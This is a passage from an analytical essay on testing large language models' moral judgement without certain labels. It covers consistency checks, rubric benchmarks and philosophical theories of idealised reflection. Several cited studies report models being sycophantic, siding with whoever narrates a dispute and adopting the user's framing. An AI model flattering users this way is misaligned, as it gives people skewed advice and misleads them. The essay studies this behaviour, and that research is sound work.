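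These rules make it harder for testers to change labels in a model's favour and make each change traceable to a reason, but they do not ensure that the new labels are right. A blind panel of eighteenth-century Prussian husbands could have reviewed every label, written down its reasons in advance, and still agreed that wives should obey their husbands. Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned get a fair hearing would have helped more, because the panel would have had to include some wives or at least listen to them. Testers can likewise include people affected by the verdicts among their reviewers, except in cases about animals or future generations.

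## Checks that need no correct verdict

Testers can find some of a model's mistakes even when nobody can be sure of the labels. If a model tells one user that an act is permissible and another that the same act is wrong, at least one answer is mistaken, though testers may not know which.

### Contradictions and the minimum error rate

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this approach for tasks where a model may be better than any human, so nobody can supply the correct answers. Testers find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related that way too. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, if a chessboard has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better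 than people, usually gave such positions nearly the same value, but in a few cases rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%.

The same team asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail, then asked again after making each suspect's record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail at first and granted it when the record was worse. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone would defend both decisions.

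Contradictions also put a lower limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a tester asks about n separate pairs of questions, and the model's answers contradict each other in a share c of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least cn of the 2n answers are wrong, which is an error rate of at least c/2. If 200 of 1,000 pairs are contradictory, at least 10% of the 2,000 answers are wrong. To extend the result to new pairs, the tester must allow for chance. The one-sided Hoeffding margin for 1,000 cases is 3.9 points, so the contradiction rate is probably at least 16.1%, and the error rate at least 8%.

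This minimum changes only if people change their minds about whether the answers conflict, not if they revise their moral verdicts. No answer can appear in more than one pair, because one wrong answer compared with ten right ones produces ten contradictions but only one mistake.

The minimum may be far below the true error rate. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and both questions in each pair have the same correct answer. A contradictory pair then contains exactly one mistake, while a consistent pair contains either none or two. If the contradiction rate is c, the error rate could be anything from c/2 to 1 − c/2, so a contradiction rate of 20% allows an error rate between 10% and 90%. Reversing every answer of a model that is always right would produce a model that is always wrong and just as consistent. A tester needs to trust at least one verdict to tell those two models apart.

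The calculation also assumes that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Fluri and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for chess. But if two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, a model can recommend one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake. If it instead says on Monday that the first patient *must* get the kidney and on Tuesday that the second must, its claims conflict, and both are wrong if the doctor may choose either patient. Testers can avoid counting some harmless variation as error by asking what is required, permitted or forbidden, and by letting the model answer that either choice is acceptable.

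Evaluators can also assign the model a moral outlook. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests whether models judge slightly varied scenarios consistently when told to keep to one ethical stance. If a model told to judge as a utilitarian changes its verdict when everyone's welfare stays the same, we can't excuse the change by pointing to reasonable disagreement over moral theories.

### Retelling the same dilemma

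In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) applied consistency checks to 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied some of the stories in ETHICS. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault in each post, and could also decline to give a verdict. Another model then edited the posts in 11 ways, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and thought all of them preserved the central conflict.

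Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than noise, since about 8% of verdicts changed when the models judged an unedited post again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts overall, and 27.3% when the new version was in the third person and called the narrator "the main person".

If every post has one correct verdict and the third-person versions left out nothing relevant, at least 13.7% of the answers in those pairs were wrong. Both assumptions are doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva grant that a change of perspective can subtly affect what a story implies about someone's intentions, and some posts probably have more than one acceptable verdict. Verdicts also changed most often where it is least clear that a change is a mistake. Edits changed a model's verdict 54.0% of the time when it had originally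 said that no one was at fault, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her very anxious. Three of the four models first said that no one was at fault. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The new sentence adds nothing about how he treated his girlfriend, though a person might also find him less sympathetic after reading it.

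Some of the other added sentences did contain evidence. If a narrator admits to having reacted this way before, a model may be right to change its verdict. Edits of this kind, which also included reports of what other people thought, changed 10.8% of verdicts. We can't tell from that figure how many of the changes were errors.

A changed verdict is harder to excuse when the story stays the same. On 100 unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the posts to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the sample had more contested cases than the forum normally does. The rates for typical posts would probably be lower.

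Removing the instructions changed 55% of verdicts. But without them, the models gave ordinary advice, which another model had to convert into verdicts. Two people who tried the same conversion on a sample with many ambiguous answers agreed only 66.1% of the time, so some of the changes may come from the conversion.

A benchmark that uses one format for every question can't show whether a model's verdicts change with the format. A model might match 90% of the labels when it gives its verdict first and many fewer when it gives its explanation first, and users will ask for both orders.

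### Training a model to be consistent

A model can pass many consistency checks and still make poor judgements. For example, a model that says no one is at fault, whatever the story, will give the same verdict however a story is retold. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note a similar problem with forecasts. A model that gives every event a 50% chance passes several checks, including one that requires the chances of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%.

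Forecasting is still a good way to test whether consistency is a sign of accuracy, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but weak or negative for some other checks. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the team adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent on particular checks, accuracy did not reliably improve, and neither did consistency on other checks.

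Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but GPT-4's answers became slightly less consistent across rewordings of the same question.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to improve models' moral judgement. They thought that a model trained to argue well might also learn to judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. A logic program confirmed that, as formally stated, each dilemma contained two duties, and that a person could fulfil either one but not both.

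The researchers then had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argue about each dilemma from five ethical perspectives. Each time, the model wrote eight arguments and acted as its own judge, comparing every pair in both orders. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training used no correct verdicts. It rewarded the arguments that won most often, with an adjustment to discourage long answers.

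The researchers tested the model on three existing benchmarks, both before and after training. With 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the first, they checked whether the model changed its verdict when they reversed the order of the two options. With the second, a set of 1,391 requests for personal advice, they measured sycophancy, meaning here that the model sides with whoever is telling the story, and how often the model accepted the user's framing of the problem. In the third, the model had to choose the moral of a fable from five options.

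They also tried the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, though not on the fables:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict depends on the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

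Training more than halved the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, but the model was about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' framing more often, and did slightly worse on the fables. It also sounded more confident, using words like "must" and "should" much more often, and the share of indirect, hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will base it on the easiest premise to find, usually the one the user just provided.

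Assuming one of the two options in each ambiguous dilemma was correct, the minimum error rate fell from about 7% to about 3%. The true error rate could have risen at the same time, and someone who checked only how the order of the options affected the answers would still have concluded that the training had worked.

The evidence that consistency and accuracy diverged is more limited than the paper's title suggests. The researchers trained one small model in three ways, only once each, though all three runs showed the same general pattern. Only the fables directly test accuracy, and their labels are open to question because each fable has a single official moral.

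Sycophancy is partly a failure of consistency. If a model sides with whichever spouse describes a quarrel, its answers conflict unless neither spouse was at fault. The sycophancy result therefore shows that a model can become more consistent in one way but not in another. Testers should use many kinds of check and keep some out of training, for the same reason they hold back test cases.

### Reasonable verdicts and reasons

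Snoswell and colleagues propose that testers ask whether a model is *reasonable* instead of looking for correct verdicts on hard cases. This is roughly what we expect of other people in a society where moral views differ. Under their four criteria, a reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They argue that people can cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond to different moral reasons.

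The idea of a reasonable mistake is useful because two models with the same error rate can make very different kinds of mistakes. One might give slightly too much weight to honesty and advise people to tell a friend that their haircut looks bad. Another might give good advice nearly all the time but occasionally recommend poisoning a neighbour's dog. We can prepare for the first model's mistakes in a way that we can't for the second's.

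If testers accept a range of verdicts in a hard case, they don't have to choose one, but a wide range makes the test easy to pass. If there are five possible verdicts and testers accept four of them, a model that guesses at random will pass 80% of the time. A narrow range makes the test more informative, but reasonable people are more likely to dispute it.

Testers can also compare the quality of two models' reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) broke moral reasoning into five parts: finding the relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what information is missing. They asked 590 people which of two answers did each part better. On average, 72% of the people who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. With about 12 people per comparison, a little over 60% would be on the majority side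 if everyone chose at random. People seem to recognise good moral reasoning to some extent, but they disagree about it a lot.

A model's reasons should also fit what it recommends. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas and had other models sort the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout, often gave reasons from the two highest stages for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of the middle stages.

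A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choice would be a fault, whichever choice was right. For example, a model might argue that everyone deserves the truth and then advise a doctor to lie. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife, and people at any stage may favour either option. Calling a choice typical of a middle stage is therefore questionable. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a possible circularity, since companies train models to use much the same language that earns a high stage. A more convincing test would be to show people a model's reasons without its recommendation, ask them which option the reasons support, and count how often the model had recommended the other one.

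### Scoring reasoning with a rubric

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to score moral reasoning without a correct verdict. Its 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

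*MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and others for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two experts also mostly agreed about whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows only that people can apply the criteria in the same way. They could still disagree about whether an answer should have to mention loyalty, for example.

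*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a reply from June 2026, argues that many of the criteria are faulty by the benchmark's own standards. *MoReBench*'s experts were instructed to include only what most good answers would contain. The reply used one model to check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 published dilemmas against this rule, and another to review the proposed changes. They rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. Many had combined several demands or required an answer to make a point in a particular way. Under the rewritten criteria, the average score for the same answers from 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

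The reply at least reviewed every criterion, which avoided the bias of rechecking only those that the models had failed. However, the reviewers were language models, which may find the kind of answer that language models give unusually reasonable. The new rubrics also hardly distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Both models may reason about equally well on these cases, or the new criteria may be too easy. Researchers could find out by using the new rubrics to score some deliberately poor answers that the *MoReBench* experts wrote. If the poor answers now score nearly as well as the good ones, the rewriting went too far.

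### Whether a rubric is any more final than a verdict

Further reflection could overturn a rubric or a range of acceptable verdicts, just as it could overturn any other moral label. In 1850, many white people in the American South would have put the abolition of slavery outside the acceptable range. We can also ask what justifies any standard for judging rubrics, then what justifies that justification, and so on without end. The reply in the *MoReBench* dispute already relies on one such standard, a rule for writing rubrics.

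Even consistency checks make assumptions about what matters morally, although some of these are very safe:

| Check | What testers have to assume |
|---|---|
| Reversing the order of the options | The order makes no moral difference |
| Retelling a story in the third person | The new version leaves out nothing relevant |
| Comparing two similar cases | The differences between them are irrelevant |
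| Accepting a range of verdicts | Nothing outside the range is right, and everything inside it is defensible |
| Scoring with a rubric | The listed considerations matter, and the weights are about right |

It is hard to imagine an argument that would convince us that the order in which two options are presented affects which is right. It would be much easier to convince us that a rubric gives too little weight to animals.

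The best reply to the regress is that a standard can be useful without being final, so long as it is more stable than the verdicts it replaces. Rubrics plausibly meet this condition. People who disagree about whether to eat the friend's terrible meal will mostly agree that a good answer considers both kindness and honesty. In *MoReBench*, opposite conclusions received nearly equal scores, which supports this a little because it suggests that someone could change sides on a dilemma without changing the rubric.

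Revising part of a rubric also affects a model's result less than reversing a verdict, which changes the whole result on that case. A *MoReBench* rubric has 23 criteria on average, so changing one criterion of typical weight affects only about 4% of the score.

However, criteria can change together, just as verdicts can. If the experts concluded they had neglected animals, they would have to revise the rubric for every dilemma that involves meat, pets or farming. And some criteria are stable mainly because they are vague. A slave owner in 1850 could have accepted that a good answer considers the interests of everyone affected, while counting enslaved people's interests for almost nothing. People have since changed how they apply that criterion far more than they have changed its wording.

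The reply rewrote 44% of the criteria, but its objections were mostly that criteria were too specific or demanding, and seldom concerned the moral considerations behind them. The rewrites are therefore not strong evidence that rubrics are unstable too. None of these studies compared how often people change their minds about what a good answer should consider with how often they change their verdicts. Researchers could test this by adapting the retests of moral verdicts to rubrics, asking the same experts to weight the same criteria again two weeks later, and once more after reading a good argument against one of them.

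## What the end of reflection would be

If people may revise any verdict, rubric or range of acceptable answers, it seems natural to compare a model with the endpoint of their reflection, which is the set of judgements that a person or group would hold once idealised reflection was complete. Oona's view of the surfer changed within a week, so neither her old view nor her new one is a safe label. But perhaps there is a view she would hold after considering every argument, and if a model already gave that answer, further reflection would not lead her to reject it.

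*A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* notes that philosophers mostly use the phrase for a temporary state of coherence, which a new argument can upset. Others, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, use it for the end of reflection, a stable state that someone would reach after considering all possible moral arguments. Only a stable state could provide the labels for a final test set.

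To define an endpoint, we have to choose who reflects, what information they have, and what rules they follow in changing their minds. The endpoint label for a case is the verdict these people would give once they had applied the rules to all the information and found no further reason to change their minds. A model's endpoint accuracy is the share of cases in which its answer matches that verdict. Different people, information or rules may produce different labels, and so a different score for the same model.

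### Five versions of idealised reflection

In Rawls's version, Oona reflects for herself. At the limit, she has considered every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, and settled each conflict by giving up whatever she found less convincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later also described a "full" equilibrium, in which everyone's considered judgements support the same conception of justice, though people may reach it from different religions or moral theories.

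Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory replaces Oona with an imaginary judge. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, has no personal stake or attachments, and is consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary human being. An act is right if the observer would approve of it, so Firth needs no procedure for revising judgements.

In Peter Railton's 1986 ideal-adviser theory, what is good for Oona is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want the actual Oona to want. The ideal Oona gives advice instead of pursuing her own wishes because the two need different things. If she knew every street in the city, she would have no use for a map, but she would want the actual Oona to take one. For moral rightness, Railton added a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. Michael Smith's 1994 version requires the adviser's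 desires to form a coherent and unified set. Smith argued that when we call an act right, we presuppose that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about it.

The most ambitious proposal covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. A later encyclopedia entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, and know themselves perfectly.

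Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box B in the sense that matters, since he would ask for it if he knew. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred would not include killing Steve. To reach this conclusion, somebody has to give Fred's wish to be free of hatred priority over the hatred, as well as correct any false belief.

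Yudkowsky wanted to combine people's wishes by weighing how strong and settled they were, as well as how many people held them. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where people's idealised wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open.

| Version | Who reflects | With what information | How they revise |
|---|---|---|---|
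| Rawls's equilibrium at the limit | The person herself | Every plausible principle and all relevant arguments | She gives up whatever she finds less convincing |
| Firth's ideal observer | An imaginary impartial judge | All non-moral facts, vividly imagined | No procedure; the judge's reaction decides |
| Railton's adviser | A fully informed version of the person | The facts about herself and her situation | She removes errors of fact and reasoning, then advises her actual self |
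| Smith's adviser | A fully rational version of the person | All relevant truths and no false beliefs | She makes her desires coherent and unified |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Humanity as a whole | Everything the AI knows | People change as they would wish to change, and the AI acts where their wishes agree |

These versions can disagree about an ordinary case. Suppose a father can pay for his daughter's music lessons or give the money to a charity that will treat a stranger's painful illness. Firth's observer has no daughter and may well favour the stranger. A fully informed version of the father still loves his daughter and may favour the lessons. Neither has made a factual mistake, so a tester who uses "what we would think on reflection" as the label still has to decide whose reflection counts.

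### Kelly and McGrath's objection

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a person's moral beliefs. They imagined someone who judges, calmly and confidently, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement concern the circumstances in which someone makes it, not its content, so this judgement qualifies. The person can then adjust other beliefs to fit it. If the person holds the judgement firmly enough, it may survive every argument and become one of the labels taken from the endpoint of their reflection.

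Kelly and McGrath proposed that reflection should start only from judgements the person is already justified in holding. This would exclude the random killer's conviction, but something other than reflective equilibrium would then have to determine which judgements are justified. A tester who wants to use the end of reflection to find out which of today's labels are right would first need to know which of them are justified starting points.

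Defenders of reflective equilibrium compare the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist may follow every laboratory procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and few people would blame the procedures. Scanlon similarly holds that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that her conclusions are justified. These are good defences of the method as a way for each of us to think about ethics, but they are less helpful to testers who hoped a label would be right simply because it came from the end of reflection.

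Kelly and McGrath also pointed out that people who start from different judgements may never agree, however well they reflect. Some philosophers would count this against the method, because they think people who follow a good method perfectly should move closer to agreement over time.

### Same start, different ends

People might end up disagreeing for reasons other than different starting points. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a computer simulation in which reasoners who start from the same place and follow the same method without error can still finish with different principles.

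In the simulation, a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which a case can differ from the example and still fall under the principle. Suppose the question is whether Ann ought to visit her friend in hospital, and the four features are that she promised to, that the friend wants to see her, that the hospital is nearby, and that nobody else is visiting. If the central example is YYYN and the tolerance is 0.25, Ann ought to visit when the first three features are true and somebody else is visiting too. She also ought to visit in any case that differs from this one in a single feature.

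Each reasoner begins with a principle and then works through the cases:

1. The reasoner takes an unclassified case. Some cases come with an intuition that the principle should cover them, or that it should not, and the rest come with none.
2. If there is no intuition, or if it agrees with the principle, the reasoner classifies the case as the principle requires.
3. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the reasoner drops the intuition, postpones the case, changes the tolerance, or changes the central example.
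4. The reasoner continues until every case has a classification.

Changes to a principle must be as small as possible and may not alter the classification of any earlier case. A reasoner eventually loses the intuition about a postponed case, so nobody can postpone a case forever. These rules guarantee that every reasoner reaches an equilibrium, in which all the cases are classified and the principle fits all of them.

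Suppose two reasoners both start with the YYYN principle and both feel that Ann ought to visit in NYYY, where she made no promise but her friend has no other visitors. This case differs from the central example in two of the four features, so the principle does not cover it. Both reasoners decide to change the central example. Two equally small changes would work, and one reasoner moves to YYYY while the other moves to NYYN. Next they consider NYYN, in which Ann made no promise and somebody else is visiting. Neither has an intuition about it, so each follows their revised principle. The first decides that Ann need not go, and the second decides that she should. Since neither may reopen the case, they will always disagree about it, even though they started with the same principle, had the same intuitions and saw the same cases in the same order.

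Reflection can end in many different equilibria. With five features there are 32 possible cases, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter count 128 equilibria, excluding those that accept or reject everything. Two reasoners who each reached one of these at random would reach the same one less than 1% of the time.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the simulation with groups of ten reasoners and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. Groups that began with different principles averaged close to ten. Groups that began with the same principle reached fewer, but the number rose as more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave the reasoners another chance to choose differently. These groups converged well only when their members also shared a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features by importance, the number of intuitions, and the order of the cases. Organising the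 intuitions around one key feature helped only when no more than about a tenth of the cases had intuitions.

Reasoners who usually adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually changed their central example. But if they began with a low tolerance and then met several cases they felt the principle should exclude, they could finish with a principle that covered nothing. A morality in which nothing is required would be coherent, which supports Kelly and McGrath's point that coherence is not enough.

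We can't infer from the simulation how often real people would diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they chose assumptions that make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should find it harder. That is plausible for one person reaching equilibrium, but less plausible for different people reaching agreement. The rule against reopening cases helps each reasoner finish, but it also makes early accidents permanent. Real people can go back to a case when they discover that a friend judged it differently. The simulated reasoners never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect the reasoners would agree much more if they did.

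The result still shows that careful reflection from a shared starting point need not lead to a shared conclusion. More cases would not have helped the two reasoners who disagree about Ann, since they could each classify every possible case and still disagree about her.

### Two equally good equilibria

A reasoner who could see all the cases at once would avoid accidents of order. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, modelled a reasoner of this kind, who knows from the start every sentence that bears on a topic and how the sentences are logically related. At any time she has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model gives each combination a score:

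Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account is high when the theory implies her commitments and little else. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls when she abandons commitments she started with. The weights a, s and f add to one.

She first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

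The main example has two rival principles, P and Q, and five more specific judgements. P implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and rules out 4. Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 2. A reasoner who starts with Q and judgements 1, 2 and 3 contradicts herself, because Q rules out 2. As the method's supporters hope, the best combination drops Q and adopts P, which explains all three judgements.

If she starts with all five judgements and neither principle, she can reach either of two results with the same score. She can adopt P, keep judgements 1, 2 and 3, and reject 4, or she can adopt Q, keep 3, 4 and 5, and reject 2. A random choice along the way decides which result she reaches. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, she first adopts Q and keeps judgement 1 as an extra principle. She then drops that principle because she decides that a simpler theory is worth more than accounting for judgement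 1, and finally she gives up the judgement itself.

Suppose a tester used her final judgements as labels. Both results settle judgements 2, 3 and 4 but agree only on 3, so an AI model that matched one result on all three would match the other only on judgement 3.

Even without a tie, a reasoner can follow the rules to the end and miss the best result. When Beisbart and colleagues started the process from 500 random sets of commitments, it reached a combination with the highest possible score 95% of the time. When they varied the weights at random instead, it did so 88% of the time. In the remaining runs, the reasoner got stuck at a point where changing only her theory or only her commitments could not raise the score, but changing both at once could. So we also have to decide whether "the end of reflection" means the combination her method reaches or the best one she could have reached.

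Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. With more weight on faithfulness, the reasoner would keep more of her initial beliefs, and with less she might end up far from them. They leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. Someone who chooses the weights is deciding how much a simple theory is worth compared with loyalty to her old convictions, and logic and the facts about the cases don't settle that choice.

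### Choosing the idealisation

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar argument about every attempt to define value by what an ideal version of a person would want. We need some way to distinguish changes that improve a person's judgement from changes that merely replace it. Brainwashing obviously doesn't improve judgement. But a novel could turn most of its altruistic readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors, and if idealised reflection includes reading everything, it includes reading that novel. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but once she has read it, she will think that it opened her eyes.

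The facts may not tell us which procedure to use. Full information is the obvious candidate, and it would correct mistakes like Fred's about the diamond, but it doesn't tell Oona how much weight to give desert when desert conflicts with other people's needs. A mind with full information would also have to be so much larger than Oona's that she might not understand its values, and it is unclear why she should defer to it.

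We might instead use whatever procedure Oona endorses now. But she may be torn between several procedures, just as she is torn between several views about taxation. She could also endorse a bad one. Some people would choose a form of reflection that protected their present beliefs from awkward discoveries, and we would want to say they had chosen badly. Defining the right procedure as the one her ideal self would endorse is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what her ideal self is like. Her approval afterwards isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing could also produce it.

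Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply aim to approximate an ideal self, and must partly create their own values. If he is right, every row of the earlier table contains a value judgement. Firth valued impartiality, for example, and Yudkowsky valued people's wishes about what kind of people to become. Testers want the endpoint to correct our present moral judgements, but they have to use some of those judgements to choose it.

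Yudkowsky tried to limit the influence of this first choice. He proposed that the extrapolated people should be able to rewrite the rules of extrapolation, so that they could replace an adequate starting definition with a better one. But he acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each endorsed by the people extrapolated under it, or might all lead to essentially the same one.

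If all the procedures for reflection led to the same conclusions, the choice between them would matter much less. Carlsmith grants that this may happen, at least for some questions. It is hard to think of a respectable form of reflection that would endorse slavery, so testers can label it wrong without first choosing between Firth and Rawls, but they may well need to choose before labelling the father's decision about music lessons.

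### Unseen, multiple and missing endpoints

The endpoint of reflection can fail as a test standard because nobody can observe it, because it depends on the path people take, or because it does not exist. The consequences of these failures depend partly on what makes a moral claim true. Moral realists hold that reflection is at best a good way to discover moral truths, while constructivists hold that suitable reflection makes a verdict correct.

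Suppose first that every good way of reflecting would lead to the same verdicts, but nobody can complete the process. A weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather. *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism* observes that moral questions have no such outcome to check against, and suggests that we might get closer to an equilibrium without ever reaching it. A model would then have a definite endpoint accuracy, but nobody could measure it directly. The earlier formula for reversed labels would apply, with r as the share of today's labels that differ from the endpoint verdicts, but we would not know r. This leaves open whether we could tell that a model was getting closer to the endpoint.

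A constructivist can regard this as ordinary ignorance, since the correct labels exist and we lack them. A realist also worries that the endpoint itself could be mistaken. If everyone shared a blind spot that no argument could remove, people could finish reflecting, agree completely and still be wrong. So for a realist, even a complete record of the endpoint would not be a final test set. It would be evidence of the right labels, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how reliable reflection is.

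When the endpoint depends on the path, there are several sets of final verdicts, as with Ann's two judges. Suppose all good paths give the same verdict on 800 of 1,000 cases and disagree on the other 200. A model that matches all 800 shared verdicts could score anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on which path supplies the remaining labels. Learning more about the paths would not narrow this range, because no fact about reflection makes one path the right one. Testers could score only the 800 shared cases, but these would probably include most of the easy questions and few of the hard ones.

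If two paths of reflection lead to contradictory verdicts, a realist would say that at least one of them has gone wrong. This casts doubt on reflection as a guide to moral truth, but not on whether there is such a truth. Some philosophers think it would also count against realism itself. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him, Michael Smith holds that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge. A constructivist can say that each verdict is correct relative to its own path, or that only the verdicts shared by all paths are correct.

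Scanlon's advice for such conflicts, which fits either view, is to look for the point where the two lines of reflection separated and ask whether one person made a worse decision there. If both decisions still seem reasonable, we can accept that both conclusions are justified. Testers who follow this advice would then accept either answer, so the test would not help them choose between models that disagree about those cases.

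Finally, Oona's reflection may have no endpoint. New arguments suggest new principles, which lead to new counterexamples and further arguments, so the list Rawls wanted her to consider may be endless. Her verdict on the surfer might change each time she met another good argument. Even if the list did end, she might go back and forth between two views she found equally attractive. The simulations don't show how likely reflection is to go on forever, because their designers made sure it would stop. Baumgaertner and Lassiter prevented their reasoners from reopening cases, and Beisbart and colleagues gave theirs a fixed and finite set of sentences.

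For a realist, endless reflection means only that people never finish looking for the truth, and a model could still be right about the surfer. But if the right answer is whatever reflection ends on, as some constructivists hold, then a question that reflection never settles has no right answer. A model's endpoint accuracy on such questions would be undefined, however much time or evidence was available.

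One benchmark could contain cases of all these kinds, and we can't tell which is which from present disagreement. People who disagree about how to distribute wealth might eventually all reach the same view, settle permanently into several camps, or keep changing their minds.

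## Whether value learning can be checked step by step

Testers can observe each round of reflection, even though nobody can observe its end. For example, they can record which verdicts people revise after a year of argument and how a model's answers change in response. A step check tests one such round without referring to the endpoint. A theory of learning from the 1960s describes fairly exactly what a series of these rounds can establish.

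### What a finite record can establish

Formal learning theory studies which questions people can settle by collecting observations one at a time. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold founded it, and philosophers such as Kevin Kelly later developed it into a theory of scientific method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) introduces it with the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She could refute the claim by finding one white raven, but she can't verify it however many black ravens she sees, because the next one may be white.

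A single revision would refute the claim that people will never again revise a given label, but no number of years without a revision would verify it. The opposite claim, that people will revise the label at some point, can be verified but not refuted.

If the ornithologist believes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't, she will still eventually settle on the right answer, whether or not all ravens are black. But if they are all black, she will never be certain of it. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Likewise, if people eventually stop revising a verdict, a model that always gives the latest reviewed version will settle on the final one, but testers won't notice when it does.

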